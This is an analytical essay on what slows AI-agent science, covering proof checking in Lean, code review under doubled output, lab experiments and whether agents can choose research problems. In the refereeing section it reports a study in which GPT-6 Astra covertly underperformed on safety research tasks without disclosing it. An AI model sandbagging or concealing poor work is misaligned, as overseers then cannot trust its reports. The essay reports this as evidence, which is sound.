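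hours of agent work per hour = people × runs each person handles per hour × length of a run

One person who handles 12 half-hour runs gets 1 × 12 × 0.5 = 6 hours of agent work. A second person would double this to 12 hours, and so would a model that runs for an hour at a time. The number of people and the length of each run multiply, as assignment and capability do, so neither is the only limit. Anthropic's data are good evidence that its engineers have run out of attention, but they are not evidence against the view that better models would speed up the work.

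The better remedy depends on its cost and on who is paying for it. A company that trains models can improve them, which gives all its employees longer agent runs at once. A university department cannot improve the model, but it can teach people to write clearer instructions, hire someone to read results, or start fewer agents.

However, better models may not free up people's attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's employees start on harder problems as soon as a new model is available. If a new model could work for an hour on the old problems but gets stuck after 30 minutes on the harder ones, its user is as busy as before and can still direct only seven agents. The number of idle agents would not fall, even though the seven are now solving problems that earlier agents could not.

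## Checking results by computer, by reader and by experiment

People who direct agents spend part of their attention checking results. A computer can verify a formal proof overnight with almost no human attention, but a reader may need a week to check a long paper. A test on living cells might take a technician two days of work, followed by two weeks of waiting while the cells grow. Hiring more people shortens the queue of papers to check, but it does not reduce the time cells need to grow.

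### What a proof checker verifies

Lean, the usual choice for AI-written mathematics, contains a small program called the kernel, which tests each step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. The test is the same whether a person or an agent wrote the proof. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, points out in *Lean* that users can also export a proof and check it with independent software. This is useful because any program can contain mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to interpreting such checks, mentions that Lean itself had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through.

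The kernel cannot tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, but no proof of it could pass, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If somebody accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be trivially true, because no such n exists, and the kernel would accept a very short proof. Real mistakes of this kind are more likely to be deep in the definitions, where they are much harder to see.

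Formal proof therefore reduces how much a person has to read. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a Stanford researcher's essay on formal methods, argues that a person needs to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. For example, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, while a correct version of the statement above takes two or three.

Some theorems require much more reading. Axiom Math's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, according to Xena. Many of them define the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern. At 100 lines an hour, one expert would need about a week and a half to read the definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the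 theorem was proved. If one sporadic group were defined incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that was too broad could still go unnoticed.

OpenAI's October release shows how far this human part of the work can fall behind. It included 290 theorems with Lean code, but for around 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper could easily assume it did.

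Five weeks after the release, Xena reported that nobody had systematically compared the statements with the papers. At two hours per theorem, one expert could go through all 290 in about 15 weeks, and fifteen experts could do it in one week. Human attention limits checking here, even though a computer does most of it. A modest grant could pay for the experts' time.

Checking by computer can also cause delays. Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its Fermat proof, but his own machine ran out of memory. He couldn't confirm that the code compiled until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Few mathematicians have such a machine, but renting one for a day costs far less than paying an expert to read 13 million lines.

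### The quantum Yang–Mills proof

A physics proof from autumn 2026 shows how long the human part of a check can take. In 1954 Yang and Mills wrote down a type of theory that physicists now use for the strong nuclear force (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). Its predictions agree with particle accelerator experiments, but nobody had proved that the quantum version is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. On 26 October OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof for the pure version of the theory, which includes the particles that carry the force but not the quarks they act on.

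OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, which kept it private while examining it. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were comparing the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They released the Lean proof on 10 November (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*).

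Five people working eight hours every weekday between those dates would have spent 400 hours, and the committee probably spent far fewer. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) gives the length of the written version of the proof as 1,147 pages. At an hour per page, which is not slow for dense mathematics, one expert would need about 29 working weeks to read it once. The computer check made it possible to accept the result without first verifying all those pages by hand.

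The experts still found problems that the computer could not have found. On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The theorem said that a theory with certain properties exists, but some other theory might have those properties too. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Proof checkers also don't check attribution, and the experts found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

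Some of the waiting was due to policy, since other mathematicians could have examined the proof at the same time as the committee if it had been public from the start. After criticism of the secrecy, the committee released everything else it had on 25 November, marked as unassessed, and said it would stop delaying releases until physicists had agreed on a policy. But it also defended a short, fixed delay so that a proof could be released with an explanation of what it establishes. That might save time overall, since hundreds of people could otherwise each spend days finding the same weakness in a theorem.

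The result covers half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. Solving it requires proving that every particle the theory predicts has at least some fixed mass above zero, even though gluons, the carriers of the strong force, have no mass. Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* that most of the mass of ordinary matter comes from the motion of particles and the energy of their interactions, in which gluons play a central part.

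Faster checking would not settle the mass gap, because nobody has an accepted proof that only needs checking. The problem is also unlikely to be open because nobody assigned it to an AI, since OpenAI had good reason to try the second half after the first. Stronger models, more computing power or a good idea from an expert are more likely to help.

### What people learn from a checked proof

Even before AI agents could write long proofs, mathematicians could know that a theorem was true without understanding why. Johan Commelin led a team that used Lean to verify a difficult proof by Peter Scholze. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. The check removed the small doubts Scholze still had, but learning the ideas in the proof took separate work.

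Results from AI agents can pile up waiting for human review. Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on the Aletheia agent, warns in the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. The delay can put researchers at a disadvantage to rivals, as Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge's work on the Navier–Stokes problem shows. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026), their first AI-generated proof passed a Lean check on 22 August, and they then tried to turn its difficult arguments into readable papers. OpenAI announced its own proof 17 days after the check.

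Buckmaster and Alpöge could have posted the Lean code at once and written the papers later. Waiting for a readable version was reasonable if they wanted others to learn from it. Understanding can also speed up the next discovery. In Alpöge's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, an argument released by OpenAI, in which he recognized an old method, led to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

But agents can build on a proof before people understand it. Claude read a construction from OpenAI's October release and used it to settle the invariant subspace problem before many people could have understood the original. If agents do this routinely, slow human understanding will delay textbooks, lectures and people's choice of new questions much more than it delays new theorems.

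### Reading when output doubles

Most research has no formal statement for a computer to check, so a person has to read it. The best data on what happens when AI gives people more to review come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A colleague normally reviews each code change before it is added to the codebase. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of code changes per engineer within a year.

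| | Before the goal | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its goal, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Because the company also had more active developers, the total number of changes rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

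These figures allow a rough estimate of how much careful reading people did. A written comment is a sign that the reviewer did more than click "approve":

growth in commented reviews = 3.1 × 0.21 / 0.39 ≈ 1.7

There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, so this is only about 10% more per person. He and colleagues likewise found that the median reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If the company had required comments on 39% of changes and reviewers had found no extra time, it could have handled only 1.7 times as many changes as before, instead of 3.1 times. Human reading would then have been the limit, which the company avoided by letting people read a smaller share of the code and using AI to review most of it.

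Whether this was a good decision depends on what the missing reviews would have caught. The steady rate of reversals is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but a reversal happens only when somebody notices a problem soon and decides to undo the whole change. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss hard-to-maintain code and many defects. A company could learn more by randomly choosing which changes a person must review and counting the defects in both groups a year later.

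Changes written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They attracted slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers had more to look at, rather than that authors had more to fix. The changes labelled as AI-written may also have been more complicated.

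Using AI to review code still leaves work for people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that it eliminates the difficulty of handling more changes. In that study, 89% of developers check whether the AI's comments are valid, which also takes time.

Companies that develop AI seem to follow a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For changes that did, the typical review rate was about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among people who appear to run many agents, the rate was below 30%. Their rate was already only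 about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so their existing habits explain part of the difference.

Some software could avoid this queue through formal proof. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. For a compression program, the statement to prove can be as short as "unpacking a packed file always returns the original". Such a statement is much harder to write for a hiring dashboard or an analysis of survey data, where people may disagree about which output is correct.

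### A limit of two papers a month

Scientific papers are harder to check than most code, because no test suite runs on them and a mistake may cause no visible failure for years. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152.

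The limit's small immediate effect is unsurprising, because it stops only people who would otherwise submit at least three papers in a month, and co-authors can take turns submitting. It also doesn't add any checking of the remaining papers, which arXiv's moderators screen but do not referee.

Reading every paper from October carefully once, at five hours each, would take about 210,000 hours, or 1,300 people working full time for a month. Tens of thousands of people wrote those papers, so science has enough people who could read them, but most of them gain more by writing another paper. Paying referees, or requiring authors to review one paper for each one they submit, might do more than a cap.

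Agents could take over part of the refereeing. Google DeepMind suggests testing them on objective tasks such as detecting errors, and notes that many organizations ban reviewers from using AI, although secret use is widespread. But readers cannot count on an agent to report its own poor work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some tasks without disclosing it.

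### Cheap ideas and slow tests

A new drug has to be tested by experiment, because reading cannot establish whether it works. *Conjecture Machines*, which draws on interviews with ten of Google DeepMind's own researchers and engineers, argues that the need for such experiments is now the main problem for science with agents. It starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances through conjectures and refutations. Agents have made conjectures easy to produce, because they can search a field's literature, combine ideas from several disciplines and rank the results within hours or days. Refutations are still slow and expensive because they need laboratories, materials and approvals.

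An agent might propose a gene that could reverse the aging of cells. The agent can collect every published reason to expect an effect, but somebody has to change the gene in real cells and see what happens. A chemist likewise has to make a new catalyst and measure its performance, even if a computer ranked it first among a million candidates.

The survey of 637 scientists by Codreanu and colleagues, part of a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, gives some support to this argument. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

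Among the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it verifying the AI's output. The share was highest in health and life sciences, where verification means testing in a laboratory, Codreanu told Gamble. The scientists reported saving about seven hours a week, so someone who spent a quarter of that on verification would still save more than five hours.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited them through online panels, which may overrepresent heavy AI users. The typical scientist may therefore save less time, and have a backlog that grows more slowly, than the survey suggests.

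### What a backlog proves

A backlog grows when scientists have ideas faster than they can test them. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month, and one in ten is right. Before it used AI, its scientists had 12 ideas a month, so the backlog grew by 2 a month. With AI they have 30, so it grows by 20. If the ideas are as good as before and the scientists choose among them at random, the laboratory still makes one discovery a month on average. More ideas of the same quality would not help, because the laboratory already has more than it can test.

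Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses, although he suspects that many are worth considering. Writing down a weak hypothesis takes almost no effort with an agent, so a laboratory could have hundreds of untested ideas, most of them not worth testing.

A backlog can also grow while discoveries speed up. If the scientists in the example can pick the best 10 of their 30 ideas, perhaps two will be right each month instead of one, even as the number of untested hypotheses keeps growing.

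A backlog of untested hypotheses does not show what a laboratory lacks. The laboratory might need another microscope, money for materials, or a technician to run the microscope at night. Some hypotheses could be tested with existing data. An agent could often do that analysis today, so those hypotheses may be waiting only because nobody has assigned them. A survey would be more informative if it asked scientists to sort their backlog by what each test needs, rather than asking only whether the backlog has grown.

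### Automated laboratories

Robots can remove some of the delay by running experiments at night and preparing many samples at once. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, and so are governments. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million toward a national network, and Britain has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory.

So far these laboratories suit only some fields. James Zou of Stanford, who develops ways to hand research over to AI, told Hall that the experiments they can automate are mostly in chemistry and that work with animals is much harder. The equipment is also expensive, and robots that handle real materials raise safety problems that software does not. Some of these limits will probably weaken as robots improve.

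Other delays would remain even with perfect robots. Suppose a test on cells takes two days to prepare, 14 days for the cells to grow, and three days to measure, analyze and plan the next test. If robots and agents cut the five days of work to half a day, each round takes 14.5 days instead of 19:

speed-up per round = 19 / 14.5 ≈ 1.3

The work has become ten times faster, but each round is only about 1.3 times faster. A project that needs five rounds, each based on the previous result, still takes more than ten weeks.

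Robots help much more when the tests do not depend on one another. A laboratory that used to grow 10 samples at a time might grow 1,000 and still get the results after two weeks. It could then test in one round what once took 100 rounds, though no single result would arrive much sooner. The number of results matters most in a search through thousands of possible drugs, but the length of each round matters more to a patient waiting for one particular treatment.

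Some delays in clinical trials come from people and others from the biology. Suppose approvals for a trial take six months, recruiting patients takes a year, and researchers then follow the patients for two years to see whether a disease returns. Halving the time for approvals and recruitment would cut the total from 42 months to 33, but the follow-up would still take two years. Governments and hospitals could save those nine months without better AI.

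Researchers can sometimes shorten even the follow-up. If a blood test at three months reliably predicted who would relapse, they could use its results instead of waiting two years. But they would first need to show that the test predicts relapse, which usually requires following some patients for the full two years. Better AI models could help find promising blood tests in data from past trials.

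### Better-chosen experiments

Slow experiments do not make AI capability unimportant, because a better model might choose better experiments. The number of discoveries depends on both:

discoveries per month = tests per month × share of tests that succeed

A laboratory that tests 10 hypotheses a month and finds that 5% are right makes one discovery every two months. If a better model raises the share to 20%, the laboratory makes two discoveries a month with the same equipment and staff. Quadrupling its equipment would have had the same effect. Tests and capability multiply, as assignments and capability do, so a laboratory that already runs tests day and night can still benefit from a better model.

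Some early evidence supports this. Google DeepMind reports a test of five existing drugs on human liver cells as possible treatments for liver fibrosis. Two of the three drugs that its Co-Scientist agent picked worked, while neither of the two that an expert picked did. Five drugs are far too few to estimate how much better an agent's choices are.

Choosing well also means deciding what to aim for. Codreanu told Gamble that he is optimistic about AI's help with this, and he describes scoring hypotheses on qualities such as feasibility, novelty and expected value, which can conflict. For example, a laboratory could raise its share of successful tests to 90% by testing only what everybody already believes, but it would learn very little. About half of the surveyed scientists said AI encourages safer projects, so a rising success rate could partly reflect easier questions.

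A fair trial would have an older model and a newer one each choose 50 hypotheses about the same disease. Independent experts would rate the importance of every hypothesis in advance, and a laboratory would test all 100 without knowing which model chose which. If the newer model's list produced more confirmed findings of equal importance, better models would reduce the number of experiments science needs, though each experiment would still take as long.

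### Checking in different fields

Theoretical physics is a middle case, because it needs no laboratory but much of it is not written in a form that a proof checker can read. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test by the physicist Suvrat Raju and his colleagues, who collected unpublished research problems that take leading physicists about a day each. In September leading models could solve about 60% of them, and GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90% of the full set.

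Unlike Raju's team, a physicist with a new problem doesn't already have the answer. If each answer takes two hours to check and 60% are right, the physicist spends 2/0.6, or about 3.3 hours, on checking for each correct result. At 90% this falls to about 2.2 hours, so a more capable model saves the physicist time even if each check takes just as long. But if the only reliable check is to repeat an eight-hour calculation by hand, each correct result takes 8/0.9, or almost nine hours, even at 90% accuracy, and the physicist would do better to solve the problem without AI. How much agents speed up such work therefore depends heavily on finding quick checks, such as testing a special case with a known answer.

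The table gives a judgment of what usually takes longest to check in each field, based on the evidence so far. Individual projects will often differ.

| Field | What a result mostly waits for | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with a short formal statement | Computing time | Shorter proofs and larger machines |
| Mathematics that needs many new definitions | Experts who can check the definitions | A shared library that experts have already checked |
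| Theoretical physics | Experts who can check the calculation | More reliable models and quick tests of their answers |
| Software | Reviewers, unless the company lets AI review the code | Automatic tests and formal proofs |
| Chemistry that robots can handle | Equipment, then the reactions themselves | More automated laboratories |
| Biology with cells or animals | Growth and other slow processes | Better-chosen experiments and more tests in parallel |
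| Medicine | Approvals, recruitment and follow-up of patients | Faster approvals and reliable early signs of success |

People determine how quickly results are checked in theoretical physics, much of software and parts of mathematics. They can check less to move faster, as the software company did, if they accept more risk. A biologist waiting for cells to grow can't do this, because there is no result yet to accept or reject.

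Even so, experiments are not the main obstacle for most scientists. Gamble reports that nearly a quarter of those surveyed said physical experiments or data collection held them back most. The share was closer to a third among researchers in the physical sciences and engineering.

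## Whether agents can choose research problems themselves

In almost all the research described so far, a person chose the problem. One objection to the idea that human direction limits science is that a good enough agent would not need direction. Suppose an agent finishes a project on Friday evening and waits until Monday for a scientist to choose the next one. If the agent's research taste were as good as the scientist's, it could have started a sensible new project on Friday. Research taste is a capability, so on this view the agent's capability, rather than human direction, limited progress over the weekend.

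A scientist might still want to choose the problem, no matter how well an agent could choose it. A charity that funds dementia research does not want its agents to switch to malaria, even if they find an excellent project there. An AI company may insist that a person approve any experiment that could make its next model more dangerous. A better model would still have to wait for a person in these cases, because the wait comes from a decision about who should be in charge.

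Some of this control takes people very little time. The charity can state its purpose in one sentence and leave it unchanged for years, but picking the best of 200 possible dementia projects every month takes many hours of expert work. If agents could pick the projects, people could keep control of the purpose with hardly any delay. The pace of research therefore depends mostly on how well agents choose projects once somebody has set a broad goal.

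The way people currently use agents does not show how well agents choose research problems. Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions in coding sessions, and scientists on OpenAI's academic plan usually bring their own research questions. Both would be true if agents chose badly, or if they chose well but people did not ask them to choose.

### Choosing a hypothesis

Two cases involving Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist are encouraging. This agent directs sub-agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. In 2024 the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. His team had spent most of a decade on the question and had not published its answer. Google DeepMind reports that Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days. The top-ranked one was the team's own hypothesis,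 that some of these bacteria take tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Penadés asked Google whether the system could have seen his files, and Google told him it had not.

Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the team's decade exaggerates the achievement, because the team spent much of that decade proving the hypothesis, which Co-Scientist did not do. The published literature may also have contained more clues in 2024 than when the team began. Still, a laboratory can save years by testing the right explanation first.

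The other case is the test of drugs for liver fibrosis, in which two of Co-Scientist's three picks worked and neither of the two picked by an expert, Gary Peltz of Stanford University, did. Peltz had relied on a literature review and decades of experience. Both successful drugs also helped liver cells regenerate.

Luck could easily explain this result. If somebody had split the five drugs at random into a group of three and a group of two, the chance of both working drugs landing in the group of three would have been:

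3/5 × 2/4 = 0.3, or 30%

Google DeepMind also makes Co-Scientist, so it had a strong incentive to present cases that went well. A fair estimate of how often the agent succeeds would need all the questions that scientists put to it over a year, including those where its top-ranked hypothesis failed. In both cases a scientist had already chosen the problem, so the results are evidence that an agent can pick a good hypothesis to test, which is easier than picking a good problem.

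### Ideas that did worse in practice

A research idea can seem better before it is carried out than after. *Beyond Autonomy*, the summary of a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a study that found this with AI-generated ideas. Reviewers had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human experts. When researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, the scores of the AI's ideas fell significantly and their advantage disappeared.

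This might happen when a proposal sounds original because it combines three methods that nobody has combined before, but the data it needs do not exist. A reviewer may miss this problem, which anyone carrying out the proposal will discover within a week. An expert might have dropped the idea for that reason and proposed something plainer that works.

The study appeared in 2025 and used ideas from a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The same talk presents a later system that tests its ideas in experiments and learns from the results. Such a system can learn which ideas work, so it may be less prone to favoring ideas that only sound good than a model that learns only from reviewers' ratings.

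Newer models have also done well at designing experiments for a fixed goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 project on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were expected to fall between the score of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between these scores in about a week, while a team of agents closed 97%.

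The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The scoring rules matter because an agent with a reliable score can make up for poor taste by trying many mediocre ideas and keeping the best, which it can't do if nobody knows how to score the results.

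*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that the usual tests of AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. Agents have made progress on such tasks, but research often has no easy measure of success. The essay bases the conclusion in its title on two case studies.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested models on the smaller choices that researchers make all day. It collected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026, such as when they were trying to find out why a training run kept crashing. At each moment, the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. Anthropic showed various models only what had happened up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice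 was better.

Anthropic's best model of November 2025, Opus 4.5, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researchers had gone wrong, when even an ordinary suggestion can be better than what they did, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview generally chooses better than they do. The increase between the two models is more informative. It comes to about 17 of the 129 moments, though that is a small sample, and a Claude model acting as judge may overrate proposals that resemble its own.

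Research consists largely of such steps, so an agent that keeps getting better at them can work longer without steering. But choosing a good next step within a project is different from noticing that the project is no longer worth doing. Anthropic still sees large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals, and says people are better for now at picking important problems, judging whether a result is reliable and recognizing when to give up on an approach.

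Anthropic considers whether these remaining choices are the most important part of research. It answers that progress in AI rarely comes from sudden insights, and that researchers mostly make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. This is plausible for AI research, where an experiment often produces a number that is better or worse than the last one, but less convincing for history or theoretical biology, where a researcher may spend a year finding a question that can be answered. Anthropic also suggests that models may learn research taste just as they learned to explain jokes after failing at it for a time. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence for that, but only for the smallest kind of choice.

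### When many agents choose at once

If a thousand copies of an agent each choose the project that seems most promising, they may all do the same work, even if that project would be a good choice for a single agent.

Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, reports an experiment in which Averroes Labs let 120 frontier agents each choose an AI safety project. Their choices overlapped about as much as if each agent had picked at random from 60 equally attractive projects. When the agents used a weighted random draw, the overlap fell to what one would expect with about 890 projects. For random picks from N projects, the number that at least one of the 120 agents works on is, on average:

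projects covered = N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^120)

This gives about 52 projects for N = 60 and about 112 for N = 890, so the draw would roughly double the number of projects under way without adding agents.

To make the draw, an agent divides its field into five to ten options and weights each by how much promising work it contains. A random number generator then picks one using those weights. The agent divides that option in the same way, and repeats this until it reaches a single question it can test. If one area has a weight of 50% and another 10%, five times as many agents will go into the first, but some will still work on the second. Averroes Labs found that the random number was essential, since agents that listed their options and then took their favorite were not clearly more spread out than agents without any help.

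An institute can put these instructions in its own agents' prompts. Averroes Labs also wanted to reach agents that other people run, so it published the advice as an open letter and tested about 50 versions on some 5,300 agents. When the original study linked to the letter, 26 of 28 agents used the method, compared with 1 of 28 agents that found only the study. OpenAI's agents never opened the letter in 221 literature-review trials, so many agents will probably never see the advice.

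The draw sometimes gives an agent a project that it considers worse than its favorite, and Averroes Labs could not measure the resulting loss. Some overlap is also useful. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős conjectures in only one of three attempts each, so assigning a second or third agent to the same problem is not always wasteful.

Other studies have also found that agents' ideas resemble each other. Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang compared 37,802 AI-generated ideas, from six models in four agent systems, with human papers in the same areas, as summarized in *A new paper says AI research agents make science narrower, not broader*. The AI-generated ideas were more alike than the human papers and stayed closer to the literature that the agents had started from. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that 12 frontier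 models from four providers gave similar hypotheses in two natural sciences. Using several companies' models may therefore add less variety than one would hope.

Agents can also get stuck on one idea within a project. *SwarmResearch* (Virk, Edds and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents on long runs tend to settle on one general approach and make small changes to it, missing better approaches.

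Bisht and colleagues blame part of this on training. Companies train models to give answers that human raters prefer, and raters tend to prefer what is familiar. The models also learn from published papers, which mostly agree with the accepted view. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern in a crystal that the theory of the time ruled out. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature would probably have dismissed it as an error. They may be right, but the tendency to follow the consensus is a weakness people share. Many crystallographers also dismissed the pattern for years, and Shechtman waited 29 years for the Nobel Prize.

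Crowding alone is a weak reason to stop agents from choosing problems, since half a page of instructions greatly reduces it. But a random draw cannot produce an idea that none of the agents would have listed. Such an idea requires better models, different information or a person with an unusual idea. Novelty also conflicts with reliability, because agents that avoid errors tend toward safe ideas and agents that aim for originality are more often wrong. Google DeepMind calls this conflict perhaps the harder problem in the longer term.

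### Narrower topics when people choose

AI can narrow research even when people choose every problem. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature*, in which Hao and colleagues analyzed 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption was associated with a 4.63% narrower range of topics and 22% less engagement among scientists with one another.

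These figures cover AI tools in general, so they are not evidence of how well agents choose research problems. They may reflect scientists' decisions to work where the tools work best, usually in fields with plenty of data. AI did not necessarily cause the threefold difference in output, because productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner.

Whether three times as many papers make up for a 4.63% loss in the range of topics depends on which topics people left. Science lost little if those topics had run out of interesting questions, but the extra papers may not outweigh the loss if people left important questions with little data, such as the causes of a rare disease.

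Bisht and colleagues expect the second kind of loss. They describe a habit of measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant, and give solid-state batteries as an example. The AI system MatterGen can propose new materials to meet almost any stated requirement, but somebody first has to decide whether the main obstacle is how well the material conducts ions, how stable it is next to the battery's other parts, or how easily a factory could make it. Conductivity is a convenient target because it is a single number, so an agent could spend a month improving it and end up with a material that no factory can produce.

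### How much of its own research Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced a measure of how far AI has taken over the company's own AI research, and reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work. The measure uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (work without AI) to AL5 (work that AI does entirely by itself). IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, compares the scale to the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

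| Level | Who does the work | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | AI, with no human involvement | 0% |
| AL4 ("AI leads") | AI does most of it from a general instruction, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3 ("AI collaborates") | People and AI together | more than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | People, with some help from AI or none | less than 10% |

To calculate these shares, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude then investigated how the company carries out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

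In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) explains "AI leads" as AI making more of the important decisions, such as which direction research should take. The definition of AL4 requires much less. If a researcher writes "find out why the new model is worse at long documents" and Claude plans and runs the whole investigation, Claude has led the task under that definition, even though the researcher chose the question.

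The 26% figure could therefore rise a long way without Claude choosing any research directions. Anthropic describes setting directions as a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5%, Claude could lead the other 95% while people still made every decision about what to study. The 26% is good evidence that agents need less steering than before, but little evidence of how well they choose problems.

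Using Claude to assess Claude is another weakness. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, notes that outsiders would need a common method and an independent check of the model that does the rating. The records may also miss some human work. If two researchers settle next month's plan over lunch, Slack will contain every step Claude takes afterwards but not the conversation that led to them. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators with about as much access as its own risk teams, and these evaluators could check how often the records miss human work.

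The share at AL4 was below 1% in February, so it grew by about 25 percentage points in six months. If it keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about 51% in February 2027 and 76% in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This could happen, but people presumably handed over the easiest tasks first. Choosing research directions may be among the last tasks they hand over, and Anthropic may decide to keep that choice with people.

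### Reasons for people to keep the choice

Some arguments for keeping people in charge are about what agents cannot do yet. Bisht and colleagues argue that models lack the unwritten knowledge of laboratories, such as which published recipes fail in practice and which materials several groups have quietly given up on. An agent without this knowledge may choose a project that any specialist would know to avoid. But laboratories could write down more of what they know, and the same paper cites a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed experiments predicted the conditions for making new crystals better than experienced chemists. Bisht and colleagues do not rule out autonomous AI scientists, and they accept that agents can work more independently in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within seconds.

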